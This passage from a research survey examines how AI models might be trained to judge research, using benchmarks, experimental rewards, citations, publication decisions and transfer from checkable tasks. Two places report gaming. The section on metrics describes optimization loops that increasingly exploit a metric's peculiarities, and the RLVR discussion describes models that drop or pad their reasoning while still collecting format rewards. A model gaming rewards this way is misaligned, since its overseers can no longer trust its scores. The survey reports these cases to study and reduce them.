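- **Parallel attempts:** two attempts at the same task begin in an equivalent way, then diverge, and one ends better than the other. The direction taken by the better attempt becomes the correct answer.
- **Detours:** within one attempt, an agent takes a direction, runs into an observed failure and switches to something that works. The question stops just before the wrong turn, and the later direction is the correct answer.

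In one research task, an agent had to repair a language model with a damaged embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token. The agent noticed that the numbers were unusually small. It could rescale the whole table or retrain it while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Retraining reduced the loss from about 10.5 to 7.38 in one attempt, while rescaling reduced it only to 10.15 in the other.

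GPT-5.6 Sol read the records and produced 4,657 candidate forks, most of which it rejected under strict rules about evidence. Four other models then removed a question if all four could guess the answer from the wording of the options, or if any of them disagreed with the answer after reading the full record. This left 502 questions, 112 of them about research. Two people reviewed 100 of these. After seeing the outcomes, they expressed a clear preference 172 times and agreed with the label 170 times.

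This agreement shows that the labels match what happened, but not that a good researcher could have known the answer in advance. One attempt in each direction isn't enough to fully separate a bad choice from bad luck or poor work later on, though the filters remove many unclear cases.

#### How well models choose

Each model answered every question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and got credit only if it was right both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the 14 models, at 59.7%.

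The models averaged 62.3% accuracy when a decisive fact was already in the record, but only 21.0% when finding out which direction was better would take substantial further work. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest barely changed its accuracy (−0.2 points). Some of the hardest forks may be unpredictable.

Skill at these choices also differs from general programming skill. On the engineering questions, models' accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with their scores on SWE-bench Verified.

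#### What training improved

Pan and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on the engineering questions, using distillation instead of reinforcement learning. One copy of the model was given the direction that had worked and wrote out reasoning that led to it. A second copy, which saw only the question, learned to reproduce that reasoning. The second copy's accuracy on tasks not used in training rose from 30.0% to 47.9%.

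The trained model then advised an agent on 41 new software tasks. For each fork, the agent received a note describing the situation, the direction to take and the direction to avoid.

| Advice | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 14.6% |
| From the trained model | 33.7% |
| Always correct | 39.0% |

The gain is large, but better judgment may account for only part of it. The forks came from earlier attempts at the same 41 tasks, so the agent could learn from even imperfect notes where the important decisions were and what the options were. Advice from the untrained model would have been a useful comparison, because it would have included the same hints but worse choices.

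Training may have raised accuracy partly by teaching the model to distrust whichever option looks better at first. The untrained model got only 42.7% of individual answers right, less than the 50% expected from guessing. Every detour question starts where an agent went wrong, and the filters removed many obvious questions, so the wrong option is often the tempting one. Distrusting the option that looks better would do harm in ordinary work, where the obvious choice is usually fine.

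Even so, this is good evidence that recorded outcomes can improve decisions on new tasks. It is weaker evidence about research, because all the training questions came from software engineering.

### What experimental rewards cost

If an H100 GPU costs $2.50 an hour to rent, training on attempts as long as those in TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn limit to 40 GPU-hours, would cost:

- 40 × $2.50 = $100 for one attempt
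- 8 × $100 = $800 for a group of eight
- 10,000 × $800 = $8 million for 10,000 groups

A leading laboratory could easily afford this, but it might not want to wait. With 64 tasks in each training step, 10,000 groups make only 156 steps. Even if 512 GPUs run all of a step's attempts at once, each step takes 40 hours and the training run takes about 260 days. Running more tasks per step would shorten the run but give the model fewer updates.

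Shorter experiments are much cheaper. In the pre-training study, a round tested 128 ideas on eight GPUs each for 25 minutes, which comes to about 427 GPU-hours. At the same price per GPU-hour, all 68 rounds would cost about $73,000, though running all 128 ideas at once takes 1,024 GPUs.

Many real experiments take longer. *AgentJet* (2026), which describes a system for training agents, reports that a single reinforcement learning experiment often lasts more than ten hours and sometimes several days. Large experiments cost too much to use as training rewards. One that occupies 1,000 GPUs for a week costs $420,000, so 10,000 groups of eight such experiments would cost $33.6 billion. Good judgment is most valuable for decisions about experiments of that size.

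Forking a project at a decision can reduce the total hours needed. If a 40-hour project reaches a decision after 30 hours, a laboratory can save the project's state and run eight continuations of ten hours each. That takes 110 hours in total, compared with 320 for eight complete projects. The reduction is smallest for early decisions, which often matter most.

### How noise affects the reward

Researchers repeat noisy experiments before trusting a small difference. Suppose they want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of runs that each recipe needs is approximately

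*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.7 / *d*²,

where *d* is the true difference divided by the standard deviation of identical runs. A difference of one standard deviation takes about 16 runs per recipe, and half that difference takes about 63. At $100 a run, comparing two recipes would cost $3,200 in the first case and $12,600 in the second.

Training doesn't need this much certainty about each comparison. Even when two recipes differ by only half a standard deviation, the better one scores higher in 64% of comparisons between single runs. The errors are random, so they average out over many groups. Testing new ideas is usually a better use of the compute than rerunning old ones.

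Noise still makes training more expensive. If the true quality of a model's ideas has half the standard deviation of the noise, only 0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 20% of the variance in scores reflects the quality of the ideas. The model then needs roughly five times as many groups to learn the same amount, which would raise the cost from $8 million to $40 million.

GRPO can amplify noise in experiment scores because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. If eight ideas are equally good, chance differences between their scores produce advantages as large as real differences would. Dr. GRPO avoids this problem by skipping the division.

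### Cheaper substitutes for real experiments

#### Smaller experiments

In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues at Meta (2026) made experiments small enough for ordinary reinforcement learning. They wanted to train agents on tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, but running an agent's code once took an average of 196 seconds. Shrinking the original datasets would have invalidated the grading, because the original test sets and human competitors' scores would no longer apply.

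The researchers instead had AI agents turn 60 existing tasks into 848 new ones, each with only 50 to 200 examples. For every new task, the agents invented a hidden rule that generates the correct answers, then solved the task with several simple methods to set the score thresholds. The average run on the new tasks took 14 seconds.

After training on these tiny tasks, a model with 30 billion parameters would have won medals in six of 22 real competitions, up from three. With two other kinds of agent software, its medal count rose from four to six in one case and didn't change in the other. On 62 other competitions, its average score improved with both kinds of agent software tested. Part of the gain came from better reliability, as the share of valid submissions in the 22 competitions rose from 68% to 100%.

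Small experiments mislead when the best choice depends on scale. For example, two training recipes might have losses, above the lowest achievable loss, of *C*^−0.05 for recipe A and 1.1 × *C*^−0.07 for recipe B, where *C* is compute as a multiple of that used in a small test. Recipe A does clearly better in the small test, but recipe B overtakes it at about 117 times the compute. A model that earns rewards only from small tests would learn to choose A.

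When the recipe stays the same, researchers can run it at several sizes and extrapolate. But a research agent changes the recipe, and *Athanor* (2026), which describes an agent system for post-training research, points out that no stable scaling law is known for post-training in that case. In the January 2026 study, Si and colleagues didn't test whether their best ideas still helped at a larger scale.

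#### Old experiments

Rewards can be learned from the thousands of experiments that laboratories have already run. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, trained a model on the history of a shared codebase, which records each change and what happened afterward. The model first learned to imitate changes that had succeeded. A second model, the verifier, learned from both successes and failures to predict how useful a change would be, and its predictions then served as rewards.

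The team, which includes researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, tested the method on an industrial recommender system. In real training runs, 69% of their model's first proposals succeeded, compared with 32% for human experts and 31% for GPT-5.5. Their model has only 8 billion parameters, so the result suggests a laboratory's own records can be very valuable. The result doesn't show general research skill, because a model mostly learns from one system's history what works on that system.

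In the experiments on training, the predicted reward rose on the task the model had trained on but fell slightly on other tasks. The model also concentrated on fewer kinds of method. Measures of variety in method changed by 18% to 29%, while those of variety in wording changed by only 2% to 8%. A penalty for repeated wording, like the one Si and colleagues tried on the post-training problem, could easily miss this narrowing of methods.

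A better verifier made the narrowing worse. As its accuracy at ranking pairs of changes rose from 55% to 67% and then 83%, the share of ideas from the most common family of methods rose from 49.1% to 58.8% and then 62.5%. An accurate verifier consistently favors the family that does best on average, and GRPO keeps reinforcing that family. Zou and colleagues counter this by reducing the reward for ideas from families that usually score well, except for the best idea in each family. On the recommender system, this raised the chance that at least one of three proposals succeeded from 79% to 83%.

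Old records also contain only the changes that somebody thought worth trying. They offer little guidance on a new kind of idea.

#### Predicted results

A model can also predict the result of an experiment instead of running it. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) did this for Kaggle tasks in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*. GPUs can efficiently generate many solutions at once, but each solution needs its own machine to run. So they used a frozen copy of the starting model to predict the scores, and ran the solutions for only about 10% of the groups. They used the real results to correct systematic errors in the predictions, and gave those results more weight in training.

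| Source of the rewards | GPU-hours, 4-billion-parameter agent | Score | GPU-hours, 9-billion-parameter agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real runs only | 883 | 15.2 | 1,174 | 18.8 |
| Predictions only | 269 | 12.9 | 330 | 16.1 |
| Corrected predictions with about 10% real runs | 286 | 16.4 | 349 | 21.6 |

The score is the average percentile the agent would have reached among human competitors, on competitions outside its training set. The mixture scored slightly higher than real runs alone and used about a third of the compute. It needed the correction, because mixing predictions and real results without it scored only 13.5 and 16.8.

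Yang and colleagues also analyzed random and systematic prediction errors mathematically. Smaller training steps reduce the harm from random errors, but an uncorrected systematic error limits the score a model can reach, however long it trains. For example, if the predictor scores an unfamiliar method too low, the model will propose it less often. Few of the real runs will then involve that method, so the error may go unnoticed.

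Predictions are also least useful for experiments with surprising results, which are the ones researchers most need to run. Kaggle tasks are fairly familiar to language models, which probably made the results here easier to predict.

Checking a small share of results could also make small experiments safer. A laboratory could repeat a few of them at a larger scale and use the differences in results to correct the rest, provided those few include unusual ideas.

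### Does a metric reward judgment or only optimization?

A model can raise a score by understanding a problem or by finding changes that happen to suit the test. In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in loops like Karpathy's autoresearch, which keep a code change if it improves a metric. They ran the loops on four tasks, from pre-training to writing prompts, and regularly checked the results on separate tests.

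After 300 rounds, gains on the loop's own metric were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as those on the separate tests. Some of this gap is harmless, because the separate tests used different kinds of data and even a sound improvement may not carry over fully. But the gap widened as the loops continued, which suggests that the gains came increasingly from exploiting peculiarities of the metric.

The number of distinct kinds of change the loops made also fell by 50% to 70% over 500 rounds, although the edited code continued to look different. The model's parameters never changed, so this narrowing can happen without reinforcement learning. Keeping whatever raises a single number can be enough to cause it.

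He and colleagues reduced both problems by favoring rare kinds of change, rejecting near-repeats, and undoing recent work when a separate test showed too little improvement. The share of the gains that carried over to tests no part of the system had used rose by 84% in relative terms. In training, a developer could similarly base the reward on data the agent never sees, so that a change is rewarded only if it works on that data.

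Some good experiments gather evidence without changing the current solution. Fu, Tao and colleagues (2026) call these "epistemic actions" in *Beyond Solution-Centric Search*. An agent might check whether its validation score is reliable, or find out which kinds of examples cause most of the errors. Their system runs such an experiment when the possible answers would lead to different next steps. It won medals in 64.9% of 75 Kaggle competitions, more than any system they compared it with.

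A reward for immediate improvement gives no credit to an experiment that teaches the agent something but doesn't improve its solution right away. A reward for the final result can credit such an experiment, because an agent that learns something important early may finish with a better solution. A metric applied to the final result can therefore reward experimental judgment, especially when the budget is too small for blind trial and error.

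Training on many different problems probably matters as well. The models trained on hundreds of tasks improved on tasks they hadn't seen, whereas those trained on a single research problem settled on a few safe ideas. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that variety made the difference. Researchers could test this by using the same amount of compute to train one model on a single research problem and another on a hundred, then comparing the two on new problems.

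A fixed metric undervalues negative results, no matter how many problems a model trains on. An experiment that refutes a popular idea could save a laboratory months of work, but if the score doesn't improve, it gets the same reward as a failed experiment. To reward the experiment properly, a developer would have to estimate what the laboratory would otherwise have spent on the idea.

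## Rewards from citations, publication decisions and past results

Millions of published papers record which earlier work other researchers cited, which journals accepted it, and which methods did better in tests. Developers can base rewards on these outcomes without running new experiments.

Citation counts make part of research taste checkable. No answer key lists the most important papers, but a program can check a guess about which of two papers has more citations, so researchers can train a model to judge papers with ordinary RLVR. When that model grades new ideas, the reward is no longer verifiable, because nobody knows how many citations an unwritten paper would get.

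### Citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact by citations. They built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers posted online through 2024. Both papers in a pair come from the same subfield and about the same time, since older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others. The more cited paper must lead by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total, so a pair with 100 and 80 citations is excluded because the lead is only 20%. About 83% of the pairs come from physics and 10% from computer science.

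The judge reads both titles, abstracts and publication dates, reasons about them, and picks the paper it expects to have more citations. Tong and colleagues trained it with GRPO, using eight attempts per pair and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. These are the results for a model with 30 billion parameters:

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers through 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
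| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at a machine learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention in news and social media | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology papers | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

Guessing would score 25%, because the model sees each pair in both orders and must pick the right paper both times. The conference pairs are fairly easy, because they pair some of the best-reviewed submissions with some of the worst-reviewed. On the first test, the judge narrowly beat GPT-5.4, which scored 81.6%, but on computer science papers GPT-5.4 scored 87.5% and the judge 83.5%. Training on citations therefore brought a small model roughly level with a much stronger general model.

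Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train an idea generator. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. It writes eight ideas per paper, and each idea's reward is the share of the other seven that the judge ranks below it.

Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro), rather than people, judged the ideas by voting on which of two would be cited more. They preferred the trained generator's idea to the original model's for 81.5% of 200 test papers, and for 83.0% of another 200 papers published after the training period. A generator trained against an untrained judge also beat the original model, on 73.0% and 70.5% of the papers. About two thirds of the improvement over an even split therefore came from training against an AI judge of any kind, and the rest from the citation data.

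Tong and colleagues support their use of the panel by noting that it picked the more cited paper in 84.4% of real pairs. This is weak support, because abstracts of real papers usually report results and an untested idea has none. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* also found that proposals' scores were poor predictors of the finished projects' scores. A generator might learn to write abstracts that promise impressive results. Tong and colleagues acknowledge the lack of experiments and suggest carrying out some of the ideas.

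### Publication decisions

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) object that citations take years to accumulate and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections, so they trained models on editors' decisions instead. Experts sorted the journals in eight social sciences into four tiers. The researchers reduced each article to a short pitch containing its research question and theory, without its methods, results, authors or journal. A model then predicted the journal's tier from the pitch.

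They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate correct answers, with 2,094 to 5,593 pitches per field. Training 24 models cost only about $80 in fees and 72 GPU-hours. The best model in each field scored between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology), where guessing would score 25%. In management, the researchers also tested 48 journal editors and editorial board members:

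| Who predicted the tier | Accuracy in management |
|---|---|
| Average of 11 leading models, without fine-tuning | 31.1% |
| Average expert | 36.2% |
| Model trained with reinforcement learning to reason first | 40.3% |
| Majority vote of experts, ties excluded | 41.6% |
| Four fine-tuned models | 55.0–59.2% |

These numbers probably exaggerate the difference in judgment. A good score requires knowing where one tier ends and the next begins, which the fine-tuned models could learn from thousands of examples. The experts agreed moderately about the order of the pitches but drew the boundaries in different places, and six of the 11 leading models never used the lowest tier. When Gong and colleagues asked which of two pitches came from the higher tier, GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time without fine-tuning and 84.3% with it. This pairwise test better indicates how useful such a judge would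 be as a reward, because GRPO mainly relies on how attempts compare with each other.

A model might also learn the typical subjects and style of each journal. Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models score close to chance, so surface cues alone can't reveal the tier. But fine-tuning could teach a model which tier those cues indicate. Models trained on management averaged only 32.4% to 37.9% in the other seven fields, so most of what they learned was specific to management or its journals. Testing them on management journals they weren't trained on could distinguish the two.

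### One researcher's preferences

Experts disagree about research, so a developer might train a model on the preferences of one person. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, had two doctoral researchers and three language models each rate 2,000 ideas written in response to 400 research requests. For each rater they trained a reward model with 27 billion parameters, then used it to train an idea generator with 8 billion. The generator's reward is

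*R* = predicted rating − quality penalties − format penalty − length penalty.

Before the reward model rates an idea, another model rewrites the idea in neutral language so that persuasive wording doesn't raise the predicted rating. An AI judge sets the quality penalties, deducting up to one point for each of five faults, such as unsupported claims or lack of novelty.

The reward models correctly ordered 76.6% of idea pairs for the first researcher and 80.0% for the second. When Gu and colleagues swapped the two reward models, accuracy was still 74.7% and 74.6%. Reward models trained on language models' ratings did much worse, at 54% to 67% for the first researcher and 46% to 62% for the second. The two researchers' tastes were therefore much closer to each other than to the language models' tastes. However, those reward models also received a literature review as input, which may explain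 part of the gap.

The evidence about the generated ideas is weaker. The first researcher preferred the personal generator's idea to one from GPT-4.1, now an old model, in 19 of 30 pairs, and the second in 17 of 30. Chance alone would produce results at least that good about 10% and 29% of the time, respectively. One of the language models also compared the full method with versions missing one part. The full method won 69 of 76 comparisons against a version without the quality judge and 51 of 76 against one without the personal reward, so general quality control mattered more than personal taste.

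Rating 2,000 ideas takes a lot of a researcher's time. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, used only 15 comparisons per person. Their system scores each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, importance and depth, and predicts a preference between proposals *A* and *B* from

*U* = Σₖ *w*ₖ(*s*ₖ(*A*) − *s*ₖ(*B*)) + adjustments,

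where *s*ₖ is a proposal's score on criterion *k* and *w*ₖ is the weight of that criterion. The system predicts *A* if *U* is positive. The weights start from an estimate of what researchers in general prefer and shift as one researcher makes choices. The adjustments come from rules that apply only to certain kinds of proposal.

The system uses hindsight only during preparation. A "student" model evaluates past proposals using the information available at the time. A "teacher" model then uses later results, follow-up papers and citations to identify why some evaluations were wrong, and revises the student's scoring guide and rules. For example, if a proposal got a high novelty score because of claims that later proved unsupported, the teacher can require stronger evidence of novelty. Neither model's parameters change.

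Fan and colleagues tested the system on seven researchers in quantum algorithms, with ten new comparisons each. It scored 0.693 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the best alternative scored 0.642. But the system scored 0.680 using only general preferences, before any personal feedback, so learning from the 15 comparisons added about one correct answer out of 70. In a separate trial, 20 researchers explored proposals ranked by this system and by a model that had their earlier choices in its prompt. When the rankings disagreed and the researchers engaged more with one proposal than the other, they favored this system's choice 68.4% of the time. This trial is better evidence that the whole system is useful, but it doesn't show how much the personal part contributed.

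### Which method works better

The results of published experiments are a more direct outcome than citations or journal tiers. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that conference papers had compared on at least three benchmarks. The task was to predict which method won on more of them. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and let it search older papers for evidence. On 1,585 newer pairs, its accuracy was 77%, compared with about 52% before fine-tuning.

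Twenty-five experts in language processing also judged 45 of the pairs, with five experts on each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Choosing the most accurate expert on each topic after the fact gives 27 correct answers. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, so the comparison is stronger evidence that quick expert guesses are poor than that the system has better judgment than a careful researcher.

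Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used much smaller models in a successor, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They built 11,488 pairs from online leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on one benchmark. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to name the winner directly, and also trained versions with RLVR to reason first. The RLVR reward was +3 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one, and up to one point for using the required format.

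| Test | Direct fine-tuning | RLVR with reasoning | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ideas on language-processing leaderboards | 77.1% | 71.4% | 61.1% |
| Leaderboards in other fields, recent papers | 45.7% | 49.1% | 46.0% |
| Pairs collected by Wen and colleagues | 63.4% | 67.5% | Not tested |

Guessing would again score 25%. The small models' large lead over GPT-5 disappears in other fields, which means that much of what they learned was about language-processing benchmarks. The RLVR version did worse than the directly fine-tuned version on familiar material but better on both unfamiliar tests, which suggests that reinforcement learning taught it something more general.

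### Does reasoning help?

RLVR has produced its best-known gains by training models to reason at length, but this may not help research judgment in the same way. In management, models trained to reason with reinforcement learning did far worse than models fine-tuned directly. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its own reasoning, its accuracy was 48%, compared with 77% when they fine-tuned it on the answers alone. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), models trained to predict the course of language-model training runs made worse predictions when they wrote an explanation before the numbers.

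The reasoning that RLVR produced was also often empty. In one version by Mule and colleagues, the model stopped reasoning but still earned the points for format. After the researchers penalized short answers, it repeated the same few sentences before answering. The version in the table often gave shallow reasons, such as one idea being "more recent", even when neither description contained a date. A program could check the answer but not the explanation, so the reward provided little incentive for good explanations.

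Reasoning may help stronger models more. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) measured how much of the variation in experimental results models' predictions explained. Raising the reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased this share from 0.35 to 0.49 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra, but barely changed it for two weaker models. The models in the fine-tuning studies may have been too weak to reason usefully about research.

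### Fame, fashion and presentation

A paper can attract citations because its authors are famous, its topic is fashionable or its abstract is well written. Tong and colleagues hid the authors' names, but the judge could still learn to recognize the topics that famous laboratories work on. So they tested the judge on 541 pairs of papers co-written by the same computer science professor, with both papers in a pair from the same subfield and quarter of the year. They also tested it on 245 pairs of papers on closely related topics. Training improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points on these tests, so fame and broad topic can't explain most of what the judge learned.

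Neither test distinguishes a good idea from a well-written abstract or a strong reported result. Wen and colleagues removed results from their descriptions and checked whether the system used other shortcuts. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas hardly affected accuracy. They also tested 289 features that a language model suggested the system might favor, such as complex mathematics. Average accuracy was 81.3% when the winning idea had more of the feature and 68.5% when it had less. The system therefore relied on such features to some extent, but it was usually right even when they favored the losing idea.

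These controls show that a judge can predict the verdict without relying mainly on fame or style, but not that the verdict was deserved. If researchers cite papers because many people are working on the same topic, an accurate judge will learn to favor crowded topics, and a generator trained to score well with that judge will propose more work on them.

Fashions and standards also change. Gong and colleagues trained a model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles published after June 2025. It scored 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles, and it placed too many pitches in the top tier.

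### Missing failures

Researchers publish far more successes than failures. If a new method beats its baseline with certain odds, the odds in the published record are

published odds = true odds × (share of successes published / share of failures published).

Suppose new methods beat their baselines 10% of the time, and researchers publish 80% of the successes and 5% of the failures. Successes are then 16 times as likely to be published as failures, so 64% of published comparisons show a success. A model that always predicts that the new method will win would be right 64% of the time on published papers but only 10% of the time in a laboratory.

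Publication bias does less harm to rankings of ideas than to a laboratory's decision about whether to run an experiment. If the bias makes every idea's odds of success look higher by the same factor, their order stays the same, and GRPO can still reinforce the better ideas. In practice, the factor varies, because the failure of a famous method is easier to publish than the failure of an obscure one. Correcting for the bias also can't recover lessons from failures that nobody wrote down.

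The most relevant test, by Wen and colleagues, used unpublished ideas that researchers had implemented whether or not they worked, so the results didn't depend on publication. The test compared each idea with its baseline, and the system was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

### Knowledge from the future

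A model that appears to predict an outcome may have seen it in its training data. Tong and colleagues addressed this by testing their judge on 194 pairs of papers published after the release of their base model. Training still raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%, so the judge's accuracy didn't come only from memorized papers. In Wen's test set, every pair includes at least one method published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the system could search only papers from before that date.

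Leakage can also come from how researchers divide the data. Mule and colleagues let no idea appear in both the training and test sets, but the two sets cover the same leaderboards and years. The model could learn from a 2023 paper which family of methods eventually won, then use that knowledge to judge two ideas from 2020. This may partly explain why it was so much more accurate on those leaderboards than elsewhere.

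Fan and colleagues face the problem most directly because they deliberately show their teacher model later outcomes. A filter rejects any revision that mentions those outcomes or depends on information a proposal wouldn't contain. This keeps explicit answers out of the student's instructions, but they don't claim to control what the underlying model retains from its original training.

Removing the results from a paper doesn't fully recreate the choice researchers faced before they did the work. The description of a finished method leaves out the variants that failed and includes details that took months of experiments to settle. A researcher choosing between two plans has much vaguer descriptions to work from. Developers could avoid this problem by using proposals written before the work began, such as grant applications, together with records of what happened afterward.

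### Ideas the field overlooked

A model that perfectly reproduced past judgments would also reproduce their mistakes. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers get few citations at first and become influential much later. Gong and colleagues warn that publication decisions may favor incremental work and dominant schools of thought. High average accuracy could hide this problem, because if one pair in 100 involves an overlooked breakthrough, a judge that misses them all loses only one percentage point of accuracy.

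In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had systems generate ideas from the literature up to a cutoff date, matched the ideas to papers from the next 30 months, and scored them by those papers' citations and acceptance at conferences and journals. Ideas that AI judges considered more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29). Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that sound novel but never turn into real research. However, the result is hard to interpret because a good idea that nobody tried would also score poorly. The expert reviewers in *IdeaTaste* give Jiang's explanation some support, because they rated the proposals that resembled no human paper least likely to succeed.

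A better test would use papers whose reputations changed. Researchers could train a judge only on citations up to a certain year, then ask it which of several papers that were equally obscure at that point later became important. Success would show that a judge can learn more from citations than the field's opinion at the time.

Future citations may be a worse source of rewards than past ones. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), language models chose up to ten papers to cite from a list of 30, without seeing the papers' citation counts. Eleven models from three organizations kept choosing many of the same papers and ignoring others, while human experts showed no comparable effect. As AI writes more of the scientific literature, citation counts will increasingly reflect these models' shared preferences, and a judge trained on those counts would learn to agree with other models.

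## Whether skill from checkable tasks carries over to judgment

Citations, rubrics and small experiments are proxies for research judgment, which nobody can grade directly. Developers wouldn't need these proxies if judgment improved as a by-product of training on code and mathematics. A model might, for example, learn to look for its own errors on checkable tasks and then do the same on tasks that no program can grade.

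### What might carry over

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and they lead to different predictions.

| What carries over | Prediction about judgment | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Habits, such as checking a result or backtracking from a failed approach | It improves where those habits help and gets worse where they hurt | Models check their code more carefully but not their experiments |
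| Better use of long reasoning | Extra thinking time improves research decisions | Longer thinking leaves those decisions no better |
| A head start in learning | Models need far fewer examples of research decisions, but still need some | Models need as many examples as before |
| General gains from larger models and better training | It improves along with nearly everything else | Some abilities stay flat while the rest improve |

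More reasoning effort helped the strongest models predict experimental results, but it barely changed how well GPT-5.6 Sol chose between two next steps.

In Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra described the head start. After ten million attempts at video games, a model might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world work, instead of ten million, to become a lawyer or a machine learning engineer. If each example cost $100, about the price of a 40-hour experiment on one GPU, the total would fall from $1 billion to $1 million. The 10,000 examples would still need grading, but a laboratory could afford to have experts do it.

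*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes general progress as "a tide that lifts many boats", though its scores show that at least one ability has not improved. On a test of ten broad abilities, GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. A researcher needs that ability to learn from months of failed experiments.

### Mathematics training tested on other subjects

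*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models. Most of the models that did well at mathematics didn't carry their gains over to other subjects. The training method seemed to matter. When the researchers trained one model on mathematics alone, reinforcement learning generalized well, while imitating worked solutions often made the model forget other skills.

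*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) introduced Guru, a set of 92,000 checkable problems in six subjects. Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the reinforcement learning used other subjects. They improved much at logic, simulation and questions about tables only when they trained on those subjects directly. Pretraining includes far more mathematics, code and science, so training on other subjects may have helped models use skills they already had. If so, training on checkable tasks may do little for research judgment, because published papers show little of it for models to learn during pretraining.

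Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the comparison on two models from different companies, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT. They trained both with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems that Huan's team had collected. The training ran for 200 steps of 512 problems with 16 attempts each, or about 1.6 million attempts. They trained another version of the Qwen model on 5,000 coding problems as well. For comparison, they trained both models to imitate 40,000 worked solutions from a larger Qwen model.

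Reinforcement learning improved the models' mathematics every time, but those gains didn't reliably predict its effects on other tasks. On many tasks outside mathematics, the same training data improved one model and made the other worse. Adding code problems helped with coding but not with everything else. Training by imitation made Gemma worse on every subject outside mathematics, yet the Qwen model trained by imitation beat the reinforcement learning versions on a set of hard science questions.

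One of the clearest gains came on a puzzle called BoxNet, which the Qwen model could rarely solve. Training on mathematics raised its success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. So mathematics training can help a model solve a wider range of problems in another area, and solve them more reliably, at least when it starts out weak there.

### How a habit can help one task and hurt another

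Cheng and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing between choosing a strategy and carrying it out. For each of 240 questions, they compared 16 solutions from the Qwen model before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three strategies, including binary search, and the trained model used binary search all 16 times.

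About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that was missing from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Many of these strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

In their mathematical model, training changes the probability of choosing strategy *z* on a new problem *x*′ as follows:

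*π*ₜ(*z* | *x*′) ∝ *π*₀(*z* | *x*′) × ∏ᵢ [*π*ₜ(*z* | *x*ᵢ) / *π*₀(*z* | *x*ᵢ)]^*c*ᵢ

- *π*₀ and *π*ₜ are the probabilities before and after training.
- *x*ᵢ is training problem *i*, and ∏ᵢ multiplies the terms for all training problems together.
- *c*ᵢ measures how much the new problem resembles training problem *i* in the model's internal representation.

When a model learns to use a strategy more often on its training problems, it also uses that strategy more often on similar problems, whether or not it works there.

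Suppose a model can either take a problem as given or first question whether it is the right problem. Competition mathematics never rewards questioning the problem, so training might reduce how often the model does this on a typical problem from 20% of attempts to 1%. If a research question has an overlap of 0.5 with that problem, and the model questioned it half the time before training, the formula gives a rate of only 17% afterward. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how training on well-posed problems could weaken a part of research taste.

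The same formula can describe a benefit. If training makes a model recheck surprising results more often, and research questions look similar enough to the training tasks, it will also recheck surprising experiments more often. We can't predict from similarity alone whether the change helps, because that depends on which strategies the new task needs.

The formula assumes that the set of strategies is fixed and that the training problems don't resemble one another. Cheng and colleagues also tested mathematics, coding, knowledge, planning and general abilities, but not research. Their results are good evidence that skill carries over to some tasks and not others, but only indirect evidence about experimental judgment.

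### Signs of carryover in open-ended work

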